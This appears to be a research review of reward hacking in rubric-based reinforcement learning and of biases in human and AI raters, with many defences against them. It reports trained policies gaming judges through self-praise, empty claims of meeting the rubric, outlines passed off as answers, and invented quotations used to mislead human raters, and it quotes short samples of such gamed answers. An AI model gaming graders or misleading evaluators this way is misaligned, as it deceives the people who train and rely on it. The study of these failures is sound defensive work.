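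Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at Ant Group with more than 10,000 rubrics. The model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, especially in early stages that trained only a few abilities. The team collected answers with abnormally high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks. They then wrote a separate rubric to penalise these tricks, such as flattery, and used it in all later stages. Failing a critical check of this kind can cancel the credit from every other criterion. As evidence that this helped, they report that sudden jumps in reward no longer ruined their runs and that they could train for longer.

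### Re-marking the claims

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a score can come from claims like these. They compared two ways of preparing small models for reinforcement learning with rubric rewards, which Qwen3-32B assigns as the judge. In both, a larger teacher model sees the rubric, but the student model does not. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce complete answers that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

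After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, the researchers searched the answers for mentions of the rubric and for claims about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. The search flagged 75.2% of answers from the fine-tuned student and 1.7% from the distilled one. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics. The fine-tuned student described a derivation without giving it, and claimed that "the answer is at least 7000 words long" and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to the distilled student's answer, which contained actual formulas.

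The researchers then had the same judge re-mark the flagged answers (3,082 of 4,096 for the fine-tuned student). They instructed it not to give credit for claims alone and to quote the supporting text for every content criterion it passed. The student's average score across all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the re-marking, so the judge could usually recognise an empty claim when instructed to look for one.

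The distilled student's average hardly moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is a weak control because only the flagged answers, 1.7% of the total, were re-marked, which could not have changed the average much. The stricter instructions might also lower the scores of honest answers. In a separate test, an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied similar instructions to every answer, and the difference between the two methods was much smaller: 0.682 against 0.735 for the smaller student and 0.815 against 0.829 for the larger. Those answers may come from other points in training, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

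False credit also weakens the training signal. At step 600, all eight of the fine-tuned student's answers received full rubric marks on 41.2% of questions. Because the eight scores were identical, the rubric no longer provided a training signal on those questions.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned student started doing this because its teacher's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, even though the teacher had instructions to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and that reinforcement learning amplified the claims because the judge accepted them. In another run, they told the teacher only to write a complete answer, and the resulting policy learned to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and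 to "discuss the performance implications", and earned 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, though the search also catches some legitimate step-by-step advice. Re-marking cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

A person who had asked for a derivation would probably notice that there wasn't one. Nobody showed these answers to people, but exploiting a grader this way seems to require very little knowledge of what persuades human readers.

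### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many preferences at once, and nobody can observe an answer's true quality directly, so it is hard to tell which preference a policy is exploiting or when it started. A policy can exploit only preferences about things it controls, such as wording, layout and self-praise. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges that pick a score from a list favour options in certain positions, across six judges and four datasets. This bias makes the reward less accurate, but the policy cannot exploit it because it does not control the order of the list.

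Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the confusion by adding a bias of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses the model Qwen3.5-27B as two separate judges. One scores the answer against the rubric as usual, and the other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy's reward combines the two:

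$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

The value of b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9 if it praises itself, which beats a good answer that scores 0.8 without self-praise. The researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, so they can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

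"Unbiased" means only that this score contains no added bonus. The first judge is still a language model with whatever preferences it already had. To check its scores, two of the researchers hand-scored answers sampled from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tested four features: particular words or stock phrases, a polite or blessing tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. Each was the target in one run on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench. The policy in all eight runs was Qwen3-4B, a small model. Hacking appeared in six runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, possibly because these features are so rare in those tasks that the policy seldom produced them by chance.

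Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both passed a threshold: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The earliest onset was at step 68, for polite tone on HealthBench, and the latest was at step 478, for self-praise on VerInstruct.

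These dates mark when a habit spread, not necessarily when any harm began. The gap is α times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so both measures track how common the feature has become, and neither requires the clean score to fall.

Some of the habits greatly lowered the model's final score on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training without the bonus raised this to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the trained model scored 36.1, well below its starting point. Bonuses for stock phrases and polite tone led to scores of 44.4 and 43.2, which erased most of the gain from training but were still slightly above the untrained model's score.

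A general benchmark could easily have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. On a test of following precise instructions, the self-praising policy scored lower, at 23.7 compared with 33.3. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features.

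### Which shortcuts a policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean how quickly a policy finds a bias. They argue that a policy finds a shortcut sooner if the shortcut already tends to accompany good answers, because training reinforces it along with those answers before the bonus has had much effect.

They measured this with an odds ratio. Take the good answers and divide the number that contain the feature by the number that don't. Do the same for the poor answers, then divide the first result by the second. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common among good answers, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more common among poor ones. The counts below are invented:

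| Feature (invented counts) | 100 good answers | 100 poor answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing line | 40 with, 60 without | 25 with, 75 without | (40/60) ÷ (25/75) = **2.0** |
| Self-praise | 10 with, 90 without | 20 with, 80 without | (10/90) ÷ (20/80) = **0.44** |

In this example, simply favouring good answers would also favour the friendly closing line and discourage self-praise. To learn self-praise, the policy would need to produce it in answers where the bonus outweighed the lower quality.

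The study counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and used only the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun:

| Run | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench, stock phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
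| HealthBench, polite tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, the shortcut always appeared earlier in runs with a higher ratio. This pattern doesn't hold across datasets, since the run with the highest ratio was only the third to develop its shortcut. Only two of the ratios are even slightly above 1, so the early shortcuts were close to neutral and the late ones usually came with poor answers.

A follow-up with different bonus sizes supports the explanation less than the researchers say. They repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that shortcuts with lower ratios consistently took longer to find. But at both settings, the format shortcut on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the stock phrases on HealthBench, yet started about 180 to 190 steps later. The two datasets may differ in other ways that affect timing.

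Rarity probably matters too, and the odds ratio doesn't capture it. A phrase found in four of every thousand good answers and two of every thousand poor ones also has a ratio of about 2, but the policy would hardly ever produce it. The researchers use rarity to explain the two runs without hacking. A larger bonus also made hacking start earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133 for stock phrases on HealthBench.

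### How fast a shortcut spreads

The study defines exploitability as how quickly a policy increases its use of a bias after finding it. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct.

The researchers suspected that Qwen3-4B had trouble producing this format, so they prompted it directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the requested words every time, the tone in 98.67% of attempts, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%.

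The format spread slowly whatever the size of the bonus, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The stock phrases on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. This fits the idea that a policy's ability limits how fast it can exploit a judge, but the format is the only hard feature in the comparison, and the two runs used different tasks. A larger model might find all four features equally easy, which would remove any protection the format's difficulty provided.

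The habits were visible in the training records, even without the clean scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads only the questions, answers, rubrics and training rewards, and compares early answers with late ones. It detected all six cases and dated them with a combined error of 120 steps, 82 of them in the slow format run. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 points in training but didn't compare the points, missed all three HealthBench cases. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when most answers have one.

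### Judges that showed no such preference

Some evidence suggests that a good rubric keeps a judge's preferences out of the score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained only 0.2%.

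The judges showed no preference for longer answers. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. The judges also didn't clearly favour their own model family, as their average scores for the two families differed by about 0.01 at most.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges favored their own answers, even on criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

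The two findings may be compatible. Pombal and colleagues looked at failed criteria, where a judge can give undeserved credit. Lin compared average scores for mostly good answers, so a bias that appears only on failures would have had less effect on the results.

A more important difference between Lin's answers and a trained policy's is that none of Lin's writers had trained against the judges. Lin notes that, among answers to the same question, longer ones did score higher, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Lin's explanation is that they covered more of what the question required, and the comparison between the two model families supports this. But reinforcement learning with GRPO also compares answers to the same question, so it would reinforce the longer ones whatever the reason for their higher scores. The policy could then keep adding length after it ran out of useful material.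 So even a judge with no preference for length could train a policy to write longer answers, as happened in the medical runs.

Ordinary answers also contain few of the features that a policy might learn during training. People and models rarely end an exam answer by stating that it meets the rubric criteria, so a study of ordinary answers can't measure how much credit that statement would earn. In CHERRL, self-praise could earn a bonus worth half the rubric scale from the first step, but the habit took more than 450 steps to pass the thresholds. A judge can therefore look reliable on answers written before training and still have a weakness that a policy will find later.

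Giving judges the official answer might still protect against mistaken credit when a policy is trained against them. Lin found that removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to the grading. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that they are interchangeable, and raised scores by 0.074. A judge with the official answer can compare a response with it directly, which should make the judge harder to fool with a bare claim of compliance. The judge in *OPD Before RL* was given only the conversation and the criteria. Training a policy against Lin's judges, with and without the official answers, would test whether the protection holds.

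It would not help with questions that have no official answer, which include much of the open-ended work for which developers use rubrics. In Lin's study, the judges scored all six essay writers within 0.04 of one another, however much guidance the judges had. No human examiner marked the essays, so it is unclear whether the six were about equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

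## Changing the rubric to make gaming harder

A policy can game a rubric because criteria are missing or vague, because the judge is too lenient, or because the criteria stay the same for hundreds of training steps while the policy changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording. Other fixes change what the criteria require, what counts as meeting them, or which ones apply at a given point in training.

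### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing and vague criteria before training starts. A language model drafts a rubric for a question. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as an attacker and writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

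When an attack earns full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the sound criteria are still in place. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. Rubrics drafted in one go scored the better answer higher in 70.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets. Repair raised this to 77.1%, against 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

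Nobody had optimised those answers against the rubrics, so the team also trained three small models with each kind of rubric. Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.2% with the one-draft rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. That seems right, since they did not track whether the training reward diverged from an independent score. The attacker and the quality judge are also the same underlying model, so a fault it doesn't detect will probably stay in the rubric.

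### Crediting only what the answer contains

A complete rubric is little help if the judge passes answers that don't meet its criteria. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested for this leniency using 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion but left the general remarks, and the training judges marked the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one case, the criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived, but the answer passed even though it only remarked that guidelines differ between regions.

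Their repair has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. The criterion then earns only as much as its weakest score:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{content},\ \text{support})$$

If a lenient judge gave the remark about regions 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for content, the answer would earn nothing.

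The method also clarifies vague criteria and adjusts their weights between stages of training. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, from 10.6 under ordinary rubric training to 13.0. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, about half of that gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could account for part of a difference this small.

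### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Even a good rubric with a careful judge gives the policy a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the target by randomly choosing which part of the rubric to leave out at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, with a minimum of three, so the scores stay comparable. This adds no work for the judge.

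The method borrows from a standard technique that switches off random units in a neural network so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Let u be an answer's lead over its group under the full rubric, before GRPO rescales the rewards, and let δ_k be its lead on criterion k. If each criterion disappears with probability f, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

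On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, and the rescaling undoes this. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead comes from one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their groups by 1 point, the first through a single criterion of weight 1 and the second through ten criteria of weight 0.1. When f is one half, the variance of the lead is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.025 for the second. An answer that uses a trick to satisfy one criterion is therefore rewarded much less reliably than an answer that is better all round. Yang, Guo and colleagues give this as the motivation for the method but don't claim to have shown that it explains the results.

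They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test kept rising to 72%. These are the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

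| Model size and subject | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores barely changed, so dropout mainly slows the decline. With half the criteria hidden, the largest policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak science score by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none.

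The medical gains may be partly luck. The researchers repeated only one of the dropout settings in the table, the 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, and the second score is no better than the score from training on the full rubric. The science gains are larger, but nobody has repeated those runs.

Dropout also works less well when several criteria in a rubric repeat the same requirement. For example, one question in the training data is about the age at which children get an elbow injury called nursemaid's elbow, and its rubric states the upper age limit in three criteria. If each has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides or keeps each group as a whole. It beat the basic version by 0.8 to 2.8 points, though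 the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the basic version's two repeated runs.

### Rewriting criteria during training

Dropout doesn't change a criterion's wording, so any loophole is still there when the criterion returns. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria during training. The method compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy, and another model, o3-mini, turns the differences into criteria. This addresses both the gaps in a rubric and the fact that it stays the same throughout training. On a test that contained none of the new criteria, the resulting policies outscored policies trained on fixed human-written rubrics.

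But two answers can differ in ways that don't matter. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the policy's answers with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance, given the rubric. At each step, a judge checks whether the policy's highest-scoring answer to a question got its score by exploiting a criterion. If so, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that prohibits the trick. An answer that violates any of these prohibitions gets a reward of zero.

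In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric checked only that the answer was a script. The policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script and ruling out a programming script.

If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and sharpens a criterion to reflect it. For a question about music and plant growth, it replaced a loose request for specific studies with a requirement to name at least two studies or experiments. The new criterion is more precise, but a policy could meet it by inventing two studies unless the judge checks that they exist.

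The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and compared its answers with GPT-4.1's on 300 held-out prompts. In each of three runs, its win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against gaming delayed the fall until about step 220. GPT-4.1's answers had also shaped CARE's criteria, which could favour the trained Qwen model in this comparison. However, Qwen's win rate against a model that played no part in training also rose, from 30% to 69% over the same steps.

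Repairs made without a reference answer were often mistaken. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about hacking when the judge had the reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it did not. A policy trained on repairs made without reference answers scored 77.4 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, while one trained on the original rubric scored 81.2. A wrong prohibition does more damage than an ordinary bad criterion because it can cancel the whole reward. The full method also lengthened each training step by 41%.

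Li and colleagues also tested the earlier method of Rezaei and colleagues. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored higher when trained with this method than with a fixed rubric on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard (6.8 against 5.3), but lower on InfoBench (80.4 against 83.3). These scores come from a rival team's implementation, so they may not show the method at its best.

Other researchers train the policy and the model that writes the rubrics together. *EvoRubrics* (2026) does this within each training step, partly because a rubric that is too strict for an early policy gives every answer a low score, so the policy learns nothing. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead times each model's updates according to how well the reward still separates good answers from bad ones.

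### Listing faults in advance

After a training run exposes the faults that a policy exploits, a developer could list them all and restart training with the finished list. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) tested something close to this. Its reward came from a preference model trained on psychologists' choices between counselling replies, so the results apply only partly to rubrics.

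Trained on this reward alone, the policy came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay". Its score on MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The researchers then added penalties during training. Every five steps, a large model read 32 recent replies with their rewards and could add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller judge checked every reply against the current list, and each match reduced the reward by 0.5:

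$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here B_t is the list at step t, and h_j is 1 if the reply shows habit j and 0 if not. Penalties were dropped from the list if no sampled reply triggered them. With this method, the policy peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

The researchers next tried to train the reward model to penalize the listed faults. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply had none of these faults and the other had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. MindEval scores rose and then fell again while the reward kept climbing.

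At least six of the fifteen new penalties in this run closely resemble earlier ones, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists, though Baldo and colleagues describe the faults as mostly different. Some faults are clearly new, such as one-word sign-offs like "Night." and questions about how an exercise felt before the person had tried it. The study did not measure whether the retrained reward model still favoured the old habits. The model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

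So the policy probably found some new faults and kept some old ones. Any list written in advance can miss new faults. The old faults that survived retraining show only that examples are a weak way to teach a list to a reward model. A rubric can instead forbid such faults outright, as the penalties did.

Even with explicit penalties, the list was still growing when training stopped. Six of the twenty counselling penalties were added in the last 50 of 200 steps, though several of these restated earlier ones. Fan and Yoon ran a more direct test on rubrics by training a new policy from the start on the final, fully revised rubric from a completed run. On HealthBench-Hard, the untrained model scored 8.8, the new policy 9.0, and the policy whose rubric had changed during training 13.0. The final rubric therefore recovered only 5% of the gain there, and 21% on a dental imaging test. These were single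 runs, and a rubric revised to correct mistakes made late in training may suit an untrained policy poorly, but the results give little support to the idea that a rubric can be finished.

Lists written in advance are still useful. Two added criteria stopped the self-praise that He and colleagues found, at least in the answers they read, and the attacks in *Rubric Armor* succeeded less often after a few rounds of repair. A fixed list can cover the faults that its writers or attackers think of, which may be enough for a short run, but in a longer run someone has to keep reading the answers.

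### Secret and public criteria

If models exploit whatever criteria they are scored on, developers might do better to keep the criteria secret. A model can't learn a secret criterion from its pretraining data, and nobody can write training examples to match it. Early exposure matters most for a rubric written for a single question, because such a rubric gives away much of the answer, as a side measurement by Mahmoud and colleagues suggested.

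But a policy can learn a criterion through reward without reading it. Dropout hid half the medical criteria at every step, yet the 8B policy scored 97.6% on the full rubric in training, compared with 98.0% without dropout. Criteria hidden at one step came back at others, so the policy still had plenty of time to learn them.

Keeping a criterion secret protects it from gaming much better if the criterion never affects the reward. The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* could reveal the fall in appropriateness because the model had not been trained on them. This protection also weakens if developers repeatedly choose the model that scores best on the held-back criteria, because that selection is a weak form of training.

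The argument for publishing rubrics is that other people can then find the mistakes in them. Mahmoud and colleagues could find the imbalance in their medical rubrics only because another team's collection was open to them. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked 48 rubrics written by experts and found that 10 gave more of the score to the less essential requirements. The check used a panel of experts simulated by GPT-5.5, so human specialists might disagree about some of the ten.

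Review by another model cannot adequately replace outside scrutiny of the rubrics. Aich and colleagues damaged rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A classifier that used measurements of each rubric's content identified 75.0% of the faults, but it compared every damaged rubric with its clean original, which a reviewer would rarely have.

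None of these experiments directly compared published criteria with secret ones, but the evidence suggests treating general standards differently from question-level rubrics. A general standard, such as a rule against padding, reveals little about any particular answer, and outsiders can help correct it. Google already publishes its search guidelines and their revisions. Question-level rubrics reveal much more, so it makes sense to release them only after they have been used. A developer could also keep some criteria out of training and use them to check the rest. Independent reviewers would still need access to those criteria, because reversed weights would mislead the developer whether the rubric was secret or public.

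## How human raters use written instructions

A developer who doesn't trust a language model to judge answers can hire people to rate them using written instructions. A policy trained on these ratings adapts to how the raters behave, which may differ from their instructions. How closely the ratings follow the instructions depends partly on whether raters have to apply a rule or give an opinion.

### Rules and opinions

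Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named two approaches to annotation, prescriptive and descriptive, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, whoever writes the guidelines decides what counts as, say, hate speech, and raters apply that decision whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own view. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. If two raters disagree under a prescriptive scheme, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, whereas under a descriptive scheme they may both be right.

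To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

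Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People given a short definition agreed no more than people who simply said how they felt, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Those with the definition had apparently kept using their own judgement. The detailed guidelines replaced most of that judgement, at least for a yes-or-no question about short posts. High agreement shows only that raters used the same rule, which could still be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues expect some subjectivity to persist under any guidelines, because no author can foresee every case.

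Ratings of chatbot answers are often closer to the descriptive kind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total and picked the same answer only 68.0% of the time, or 58.6% when their original preference had been slight.

### Examples can outweigh the task description

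Instructions usually include examples, and workers may follow the examples more closely than the description of the task. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied this in 14 benchmarks for language understanding. The benchmarks' creators had hired online workers to write the test items and given them a short description of the task with a handful of examples.

For each benchmark, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples given to workers. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of those examples and in 60.5% of the items the workers then wrote. In QUOREF, a benchmark that tests whether a reader can work out whom or what a word refers to, about 36% of the examples used the form "What is the name", as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions. Because the task itself might favour certain wordings, the researchers also compared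 instructions with and without examples for two benchmarks. Workers who saw no examples used the dominant pattern much less often.

The patterns also made models look more capable than they were. The researchers measured this on seven of the benchmarks, using the smaller of two versions of the language model T5 for six of them and a different model for DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers. The average score was 56.4 on test items with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest, a relative gap of about 7%. For the larger T5, which they did not test on DROP, the gap was about 3%. Some of this could simply mean that the unusual items were harder. But when the smaller T5 and the DROP model trained only on items with the pattern, the average score on the others was just 42.2, so lack of practice clearly mattered too. (Two-thirds of that ten-point difference came from DROP.)

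These workers wrote test items rather than scoring answers, so the study is only limited evidence about raters. Someone writing a question needs a starting point, which an example provides, but a rater already has an answer to read. It is still unclear whether raters favour answers that resemble the examples in their guidelines. If they do, a model could raise its score by imitating those examples.

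### The instructions behind InstructGPT

OpenAI published part of its rater instructions with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In the published excerpt, OpenAI told the contractors to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave several examples of each quality.

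The excerpt also included a rule that truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness when they conflicted. A rater could reverse that order if one output was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters had to consider which output they would rather get from a customer assistant, and the closing advice was to "use your best judgment".

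The criteria also differ in how a rater could settle them. The table draws on the excerpt and on the separate questions that raters answered about each output:

| Criterion | How a rater could settle it |
|---|---|
| Keeps to a stated limit, such as two paragraphs | Count |
| Adds no invented details to a summary | Compare it with the source text |
| Contains no sexual or violent content | Read the output |
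| Makes no clearly false claim | Know the subject or look it up |
| Answers the question the user meant to ask | Guess the user's intention |
| Isn't overly long or rambling | Impression |
| Suits a customer assistant | Impression |
| Is less likely than another output to harm the user | Predict how the user will act on it |

OpenAI originally asked raters to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends the same approach, because people who share the same values can still understand "helpful" differently.

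OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings of four to nine outputs, not on the yes-or-no answers. To rank outputs, each rater had to weigh every consideration at once. Two raters from the group that produced the training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. OpenAI had selected these raters partly because their rankings matched those of its researchers. A second group, hired through the same suppliers but without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so the selection did not noticeably make raters agree more.

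Anyone who studied the excerpt would also get the training priorities wrong, because OpenAI wrote it for the final evaluations. Raters had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data.

### Confident and convincing answers

A clearly defined criterion doesn't stop raters from responding to other features of an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) report some of the early evidence in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had crowd workers mark answers for ten defined types of error. As a check, they included some answers written for a completely different request. Workers were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression affected the other judgements.

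The researchers then had language models answer in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, and labelled a sample of 300 answers themselves for comparison. Workers overlooked factual errors more often when the tone was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores that a separate group gave.

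Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and good answers may tend to sound confident. But tone affected how many factual errors the workers found, even though their definition of a factual error had nothing to do with tone.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could exploit such weaknesses. They gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was correct. A model had chosen one answer and argued for it. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Participants earned more money for correct decisions. The instructions were very simple, and every item had a known right answer.

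After the model was trained on feedback, the raters accepted its wrong answers more often. On the story questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The raters used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not taking less care. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote.

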